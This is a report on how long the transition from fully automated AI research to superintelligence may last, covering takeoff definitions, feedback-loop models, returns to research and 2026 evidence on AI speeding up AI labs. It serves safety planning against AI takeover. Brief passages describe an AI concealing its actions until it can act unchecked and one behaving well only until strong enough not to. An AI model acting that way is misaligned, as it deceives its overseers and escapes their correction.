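# How the Expected Length of the Transition to Advanced AI Should Change Safety Strategy

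## What the length of the transition means and why plans depend on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies already use AI for some of the work of building better AI. If that share keeps growing, AI systems may one day do all of it without human researchers, which is called the full automation of AI research. AI may later become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what most writers mean by superintelligence. The transition length is the time between these two events. Many authors instead discuss "takeoff speed", where a fast takeoff means a short transition. Guesses at the length range from days to decades.

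Anyone who funds or does AI safety work, meaning research and policy intended to prevent disasters from advanced AI, needs some view of how long the transition will last. People in the field worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. A regulator that takes four years to set up would be no use in a six-month transition unless someone started work on it well before the transition began. A fifteen-year transition would give a government time to set up the regulator and replace it if it failed.

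### Timeline and transition length

A timeline is the time from now until some stated AI milestone. Someone with a firm timeline to full automation knows when the transition starts but not how long it lasts, and people often confuse the two.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting for years, uses an example on the blog Planned Obsolescence to distinguish timelines from transition length. Two people could agree that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and the like, and still expect very different things of 2029. One thinks that automated AI research will set off a feedback loop that produces unfathomably superhuman AI within months, and that this AI will then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries.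 The other also expects a feedback loop, but thinks it cannot start until machines have automated the physical side of AI as well, and so expects years of change, with visible signs in the physical world before the fully automated scientist arrives.

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk now hold a more extreme version of the second view. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, quite soon, but expect it to speed up research only modestly. Part of the gap comes from how people define AGI. According to Cotra, the people with the very shortest timelines disproportionately have a mild version in mind, and measuring from a milder milestone makes the transition to superintelligence look longer.

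A single forecast can also mix the two quantities. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. This outcome requires both early automation and a short transition. The percentages alone do not show which of these they disagree about, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about the timeline.

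### Ways of measuring the length

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of the transition's length as the clock time from AI of roughly human level to AI whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present humanity combined. According to Matthew Barnett's survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose argument about strategy comes below, later called a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow. Bostrom's scale puts both in the moderate range, so the labels are close to useless without a number.

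"Human level" is also an imprecise starting point, since AI surpasses people at some tasks long before others. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project, and its Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace all of the project's human researchers. Superintelligence arrives when, in almost every kind of mental work, the AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Here, transition length means the time from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project often counts from the Automated Coder instead, which gives longer figures because it includes an extra stage.

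Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth, which requires no judgement about intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes some 23 years to double. A slow takeoff would therefore include a few years of extraordinary growth that finance ministries could still cope with, before output grew by 100% in a year. Barnett points out that output might also never double within a year, which he calls "no takeoff". The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000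 and 4000 BC, so a fast takeoff by this test would have no parallel in the last five thousand years.

Output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed because it depends on how quickly the economy adopts AI, as well as on how able the AI is. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but remains a small part of the economy until just before it overtakes everything else. Technical progress in that world is slow, but the takeoff still counts as fast by Christiano's test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and reluctance keep AI out of most industries. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. Someone worried about AI takeover cares mainly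 about ability, so growth figures may give poor warning even if they are a good historical record.

Cotra's own measure is the pace of progress in physical technology. It counts how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years across many hard-technology fields, now happen in each calendar year. A value of one means the pace has not changed. A value of a hundred means a century of engineering every year, and at that rate a country with a six-month lead in AI could be decades ahead in weapons. This measure captures what people outside the AI companies would feel, but it lags. On the fast view, as Cotra notes, physical technology does not improve much during the software explosion, so most of the transition could be over before the measure moved.

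### Speed and smoothness

Progress can be smooth, meaning free of jumps, and still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper explain how this could happen with AI. A laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year without a sudden leap.

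Much of the older literature nevertheless uses "slow" to mean "smooth". The LessWrong writer Raemon criticizes this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon has a point, because when progress is smooth, useful AI exists earlier and people use it to build more AI, so the whole process may finish sooner than if AI contributed little until the end.

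Smoothness also helps, because weaker systems can show their faults before stronger ones arrive. People disagree about how much warning this gives. Yudkowsky argues that steady growth in ability can still produce sudden changes in behaviour, because an AI that can conceal 95% of what it does has reason to wait until it can conceal everything before it acts. Even if faults do show up early, a smooth transition of eight months leaves very little time to respond to them.

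### Why slow transitions tend to come late

Cotra says in a footnote that someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for automated science. If each advance in AI research takes much more effort than the last, that both delays automation and slows progress after it.

The AI Futures Project's simulations show the same pattern. In 17% of all runs, the feedback loop is at least as strong as in the group's earlier model, where each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027, the share is 35%. Some of this follows from the model's structure, because a large effect of automation on research speeds up progress both before and after full automation. The modellers also built in some of it by assuming that coding ability and research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting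 experiments) improve quickly or slowly together. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than a measured correlation would be.

Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, is not sure this is right. If full automation comes late, vast numbers of chips will have piled up by then, and the first methods to succeed may use them wastefully. AI researchers could then make huge gains quickly by removing the waste. A stock of unused chips or ideas that allows this kind of jump is called an overhang. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman uses the same mechanism to argue that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination, because the overhang would be smaller.

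Both arguments can be sound. Uncertainty about how hard AI research is pushes the timeline and the length of the transition in the same direction, while the growing stock of chips pushes them in opposite directions. The first effect seems stronger, but not by enough for a planner to infer the length from the timeline. News that automation is close should raise the odds of a short transition somewhat. A short timeline followed by a short transition is also the hardest combination for safety work, because it leaves little time before or during the transition.

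### Cotton-Barratt and Ord on what to do about it

While most early writing on takeoff was about how fast it was likely to be, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked what speed was desirable and what followed from the answer. They preferred a slow takeoff for three reasons.

One consideration is near-sightedness. Nobody yet knows quite what form advanced AI will take, so specific safety work done today may not help with the eventual problem. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to see the threat much more clearly and fit their work to it, which could make the work several times more valuable.

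Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on social concern. If the danger looked imminent for years, support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow perhaps hundreds of times. They concede that some research goes better in sequence than in parallel, so adding many researchers late cannot fully make up for having only a few early on. But they think the increase in quantity would outweigh this, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential work.

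They also expect a slow takeoff to involve more actors, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. Having more actors would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now in the short term. It would also make the world less dependent on any one system, including one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. They do not claim that having more actors is good overall.

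The second reason accounts for most of the increase, and it is the most speculative. Multiplying "several times" by "hundreds of times" implies that safety work during a slow takeoff would far exceed everything done before it. But the larger factor is a guess about how societies react to a visible threat. Yudkowsky, answering a similar hope of Christiano's, points to Covid, when governments let regulators work at a leisurely pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. If concern grows tenfold rather than several hundredfold, a slow takeoff is still better than a fast one, but by much less.

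People who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slower one, because far more safety work would then get done. But people doing direct safety research today should generally assume a fast takeoff, because so little other work would exist in that case that each additional piece would matter more. Researchers can sensibly take a fast takeoff as given, but strategists should not, because their decisions may change how likely it is.

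Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, which would be bad in a fast takeoff, and safety researchers had opposed it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should perhaps prefer it. Even if neuromorphic AI was never a realistic option, the example shows that a property that makes a technology harder to control can also be a reason to favour it.

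A reader of the version that Cotton-Barratt and Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the advice to researchers depends on how hopeful one is, since extra work might achieve nothing if safety in a fast takeoff is almost out of reach. The reply in the thread was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because no argument about the problem's difficulty is robust and one should therefore give weight to a wide range of difficulties. If the work needed could be ten units, a thousand or a hundred thousand, and each is about equally plausible, then going from ten units to twenty improves the odds about as much as going from a thousand to two thousand. Each added unit therefore helps about a hundred times more in the first case. This reasoning fails for someone with good grounds to think the problem is very hard. The section "Weighing short transitions against long ones"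 covers how to combine such judgements with the probability of each case.

### How speed changes the work itself

Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare how much safety work is worth in different cases. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that the kind of work differs too. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people already worried about it will do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. They can work like researchers in any other field, by picking a technical problem and trying to solve it.

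In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in commercial systems that are not yet dangerous, and companies work on them for ordinary business reasons. People who start early are then in what Shlegeris calls "a weird collaboration across time" with a much larger group of later researchers who may be less careful. Choosing a useful project therefore depends partly on predicting which parts of the problem that group will neglect, given what will be obvious to whom and when.

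Shlegeris gives the example of how he changed his mind about several well-known proposals, in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems or two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He came to think that developers would use simple versions of these methods anyway, and that the early researchers had contributed a careful study of how far the methods could go. This qualifies the advice to do research as though the takeoff will be fast, because early work can stay valuable in a slow takeoff if it deals with something that the many researchers who join later would miss.

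### Lead time and the planning cases

Whether a project can help at all depends on its lead time, the time between starting the work and its having an effect. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can produce a usable tool well before anyone understands a whole model. Compute governance means steering AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, and any part that relies on new hardware has to wait until that hardware is built and installed. Verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, may need both equipment and a rival's consent.

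AI could shorten some of these lead times. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do during it, rather than by calendar time. If automation made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, even a transition of days might allow enough work to keep it under control. This measure is helpful for research done on computers. It is less helpful for work that depends on legislatures, treaty partners and chip factories, because faster programming does not remove their delays.

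This report calls a transition short if it lasts less than a year, medium if it lasts one to five years, and long if it lasts more than five. These boundaries are conventions chosen to separate cases in which different plans are feasible, and they aren't based on a forecast. In a short transition, almost every slow-moving measure has to be in place beforehand. In a medium one, governments and laboratories can finish measures they have already begun. In a long one, they also have time to set up new institutions and correct them.

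The timeline also matters, because work can begin before the transition does. Let T be the time until full automation, D the length of the transition and L the lead time of a project. Work started today takes effect before superintelligence if L is less than T + D, while work that waits for full automation needs L to be less than D. If automation is two years away and the transition lasts six months, a project with a two-year lead time finishes in time if it starts now and too late if it waits for the problem to become clear. The drawback of starting now is near-sightedness, since the project's designers have to guess what the AI will be like.

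## Estimating the length from models of AI improving AI

Whether a project can wait for full automation depends on D, the length of the transition. Nobody can observe D in advance, so researchers estimate it with models borrowed from the economics of innovation, in which research produces better AI, which then does more research. Most of this work concerns software, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips take years to design, manufacture and install.

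### The software feedback loop

A developer runs AI systems as researchers on its stock of chips. Those systems find software improvements, such as a better training method, cleaner training data or a way to get the same answer from less computation. With these improvements, the developer's next systems are more capable or need less computation to run. The same chips then support more or better researchers, who find the next improvements sooner. This cycle is called the software feedback loop. It already operates, but weakly, because people still do part of the research and better software enlarges only the AI part of the workforce. After full automation, the size of the research workforce depends only on chips and software.

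That workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. AI systems working on research tasks of up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. If the estimate of tokens needed for a day's research is off by a factor of ten, the number could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. These figures assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

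Even 20 million researchers would not guarantee a short transition, because ideas get harder to find. Each improvement can be found only once, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

### How r sets the pace

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the cumulative research done so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles once, so S is proportional to R^r. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.

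For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. After full automation, research effort grows in proportion to S, so each doubling of S also doubles the research done per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, but twice the effort is available, so it takes about 21% less time. With r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes about 19% longer. With r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research, so every doubling takes the same time.

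Small differences in r have a large effect over many doublings. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take 20 months if r is 1.5, nearly four years if r is 1, and more than nine years if r is 0.8. The starting pace matters just as much. If the first doubling takes one month, because millions of AI researchers have just replaced a few thousand people, ten doublings take about four months, ten months and two years for the same values of r. Nobody knows how many doublings lie between full automation and superintelligence, so r alone is not enough to estimate the length of the transition.

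### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort in that field grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published figures and adds a new one. They include estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for computer vision, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, as well as a range from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central value.

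| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
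| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 | 0.59–1.00 |

Most central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. In their version of the model, software growth depends on research effort raised to the power λ, which measures how much a larger workforce helps, and on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. r is λ/β, and each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today in about a year and a half.

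This calculation probably overestimates the speed of progress because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping r the same and setting λ to 1 lengthens the estimate from a year and a half to nearly two years. But the calculation also leads to underestimating the speed, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in the workforce at full automation.

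The estimates of r have deeper problems, several of which Chan and colleagues list. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added computing power. That would make r too high for a period in which the stock of chips barely grows. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field, so their result depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Economists have tested these equations on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

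### Scarce compute for experiments

Automated researchers would need to run experiments, and they would have to share a fixed stock of chips to do so. How much this slows them depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, the scarcer input caps output, however much there is of the other.

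Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case means for the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, compute does not stop the acceleration, and r still only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1, so with a labour share of 35%, r would have to exceed about 2.9. If it is below 1, software cannot keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

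Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period wages rose, computation became much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simplest version of the estimate gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. They also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, since bigger models may need bigger tests. That gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

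Neither estimate is reliable. Accounting for the size of training runs reversed the first one, which should not have changed if raw compute were the right measure. The second relies on an assumption, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, whose effect the second estimate is meant to measure.

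The underlying disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and millions of AI researchers might learn to do it better. If they can't, more efficient algorithms will not help much, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. A developer that always trains the largest model it can would still have enough compute for only a few experiments of that size.

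The transition could still be short even if research output has a ceiling. Conditions like Whitfill and Wu's concern whether acceleration can continue without limit, but reaching superintelligence requires only a finite amount of progress, which a temporary burst could provide.

### Retraining and tasks that resist automation

An improved algorithm often has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a six-month transition would leave time for about two new generations if each needed a full run. Eth and Davidson identify retraining and costly experiments as the two main bottlenecks besides diminishing returns, and argue that there are ways around both. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and more efficient training shortens the time needed to reach a given level of capability.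 Chan and colleagues accept these as possible but know of no direct evidence on how much they would help.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much research can speed up. If AI does 95% of research tasks instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed, with no way to shift effort between tasks, research goes at most twenty times as fast. Tadepalli models this problem and finds that a lasting acceleration needs two kinds of progress, and that fast progress of one kind can't make up for slow progress of the other. AI has to take over a growing share of tasks, or the human part becomes the bottleneck. It also has to do more work per chip, or automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

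Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks from time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. The evaluation organisation METR found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After subtracting the part of the trend that comes from bigger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above the 1 needed for acceleration. The return on work per chip is only 1.07.

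Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In 37%, only progress in work per chip was too slow, and in the rest the share of tasks grew too slowly or both did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not a probability. The model leaves out experiments and training runs, so the true odds of acceleration could be lower. The figure is also not the chance of a short transition, because the model covers only whether progress speeds up, and a transition that speeds up from a slow start can still last years.

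### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has more parts than the models above and gives the length of the transition directly. It has three stages, divided by the milestones described earlier, and the first runs from today to the Automated Coder. For this stage, the AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons and guesses how long the horizon must be for AI to fully automate coding. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI already gives to research, and for the possibility that long tasks get easier once an AI has learned to plan and correct itself.

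The middle stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland, one of the modellers, explains why automating coding alone has a limited effect. A team that can write any program instantly still has the same chips for its experiments and is no better at choosing which experiments to run. As Lifland recalls, unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only about 15 times in the model. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a team with taste five times as good gets five times the value from the same chips.

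The final stage, from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, is the transition itself. Its length depends on a version of r based on taste. Suppose that every tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^m, and that the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much cumulative research. If m is greater than β, progress speeds up through taste alone, which the modellers call a "taste-only singularity". This happens in 38% of simulations. It does not happen with median settings, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last, about the same slowing as in the r = 0.8 case above. Progress can still be quick without it, since the model also includes a growing stock of chips and further gains from coding, but in some runs the acceleration dies out and superintelligence is not reached until more chips are available.

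In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. Most of the increase from 43% to 60% came from factors the model leaves out, above all AI that helps design and build chips and speeds up the wider economy. The middle stage is part of this span, so the chance of a short transition is at least Lifland's 30%, if one accepts the rest of the forecast.

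The range is just as wide at the slow end. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of two years for the same span but puts the 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps more. Lifland also warns against estimating a span by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything are three years apart, yet the median time between them is only 1.25 years. A small chance of very long delays widens the gap between the median dates.

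Until August 2026, the model assumed that a software improvement raised the AI's ability as soon as someone found it. The modellers then revised it to simulate the training run of the leading AI model, so an improvement now counts only once an AI model has been trained with it. This delay hardly matters when the transition takes years, but in the fastest simulations of the old version, discoveries arrived much faster than anyone could have trained AI models to use them. The change made very short transitions less likely and the forecasts somewhat slower overall. Lifland also raised the estimate of how fast taste improves after seeing early results from an unpublished test, and this higher estimate makes the forecasts faster. The revised forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, so someone who expects governments to intervene should lengthen them.

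### Davidson and Houlden, METR and GATE

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is closer to the simple calculation with r. They start from full automation, hold the stock of chips fixed and ask how far software gets before returns diminish too much. Their main evidence is how much less computation each generation of AI needs for the same performance, and they raise the estimate to allow for gains in ability. They convert all progress into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. However, Davidson and Houlden's approach has better data behind it, because researchers have tracked efficiency for years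 and have hardly measured taste.

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written for METR, cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. It cautiously assumes that AI never automates all research tasks and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest, and it does not treat research taste as a separate skill. Research output is (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, where L is human labour, f is the automated share of tasks, C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much human labour. But in Kwa's ranges α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. Most of the remaining growth comes from chips.

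Even so, most of Kwa's simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not what follows, so it gives no transition length. But it makes an abrupt halt after automation look less likely, because research speeds up enormously even without full automation or an explosion of taste. If superhuman taste multiplies the value of each experiment, progress would be faster than in this model.

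GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, models the whole economy, including how AI's effects on it feed back into AI progress. METR's model and the AI Futures Model leave out this feedback. Like an earlier model of Davidson's, GATE starts from an estimate, based on the human brain, of how much computation is needed to train an AI that can do all human work. It splits software and hardware research into many tasks and automates them gradually as training runs grow. With median settings, it reaches human-level AI in 2034. GATE also produces a path beyond full automation, but according to the AI Futures Project, its makers do not claim that it models that period well. It is therefore useful for thinking about investment and automation before the transition, but not for estimating D.

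### Slower loops through chips

If the software loop stalls, AI can still speed up its own development by improving hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve software, design better chips, and help make more chips by automating factories and the industries that supply them. The paper calls an explosion that draws on the first two loops an AI-technology explosion, and one that draws on all three a full-stack explosion.

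Both loops are slower to start, because a better chip design is useless until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them, and a new factory takes years to build. But Davidson and colleagues think these loops could eventually become very fast too, even without a software explosion. They also expect a full-stack explosion to involve many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country.

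Hardware affects the length of the transition most when software progress falls just short of producing superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence needs ten times as much computation as a developer has at full automation, and software no longer helps. In Kwa's projections, a developer's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and at that rate the wait is about two and a half years. By 2058 growth has slowed to 1.25-fold a year, and the wait would be about ten years. This is another reason why late automation could bring a long transition, unless AI speeds up chip production. Lifland thinks even a year of automated hardware work might make a substantial difference. Another of the AI Futures modellers judged in 2026 that, if hardware automation were included, getting from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years.

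### What is measured and what is guessed

The best-measured inputs describe the recent past. METR times skilled people on the tasks it uses for time horizons, and there are usable figures for the growth of staff at AI companies and the rental price of chips. The cost of reaching a fixed test score is also observable, but Tadepalli's main estimate of how fast it falls comes from a few openly available models over a short period, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

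The inputs that matter most for the length of the transition are mostly guesses. Kwa calls the ranges in METR's model "basically educated guesses". In a 2026 comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland says the speed at which taste improves is by far the most important setting for the period after automated coding. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version increases the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both had reasons for their numbers, but Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied the question in public.

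The substitution of labour for compute is somewhere in between, since the existing data support opposite answers. Better data would have to come from the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to share it. The most useful figures would show how each company divides its research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Kokotajlo doubts that better numbers would settle the matter soon, because people still disagree about which equations to use. He trusts the AI Futures Model less on how long the transition lasts than on when it starts.

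## Checking the estimate against measurements and forecasters

The transition has not begun, so nobody can measure it yet. But AI already does part of AI research, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published evidence on how much it helps. People still choose the projects at these companies, so the evidence bears more on when full automation will arrive than on how long the transition will last. But it can show whether the software loop is running at about the speed the models assume.

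### Research tasks that AI finishes alone

The best figures on individual tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, complete a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

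OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed since March. If the researchers learned to delegate what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If they started giving agents harder work, the rate would understate the agents' improvement. The September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), also reports that over the preceding six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

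In answer to a hypothetical question, the same researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep their agents. Taken literally, the staff figure means that six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents multiply a team's labour by about 1.7. That estimate may be too low, because few people want to give up their colleagues.

### What staff report about their own speed

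Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project began basing forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Anthropic's staff surveys had put this factor at 1.25, then at 4 seven months later. METR's work with software developers gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of 2.

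Kokotajlo then assumes that the gain (the factor minus one) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of about 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. It takes 33 months starting from METR's upper figure and 13 months starting from the staff's figure. The large disagreement about today's speed-up therefore changes the date of automated coding by less than two years, and it does not settle how long the transition will take.

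There are good reasons to distrust the staff's figure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's survey gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are known to answer such questions poorly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses similar doubts, though its author would radically shorten their timelines if the fourfold gain were real.

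Counting code doesn't rely on opinion, but it can overstate productivity. Kwa argues from the growth in Anthropic's code output that its researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive as they would be without AI. But AI may write longer programs to do the same job. Staff may also produce a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. They might write it twenty times as fast, but it might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal work.

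### From faster tasks to faster progress

Faster coding helps a researcher only until the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Even if AI sped up all of a researcher's work equally, the company's progress on its models would speed up by less, because labour is only one input.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the other inputs. Models become more capable through both the software improvements researchers find and growth in training compute. Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. That range follows if compute used to supply between a third and a half of progress.

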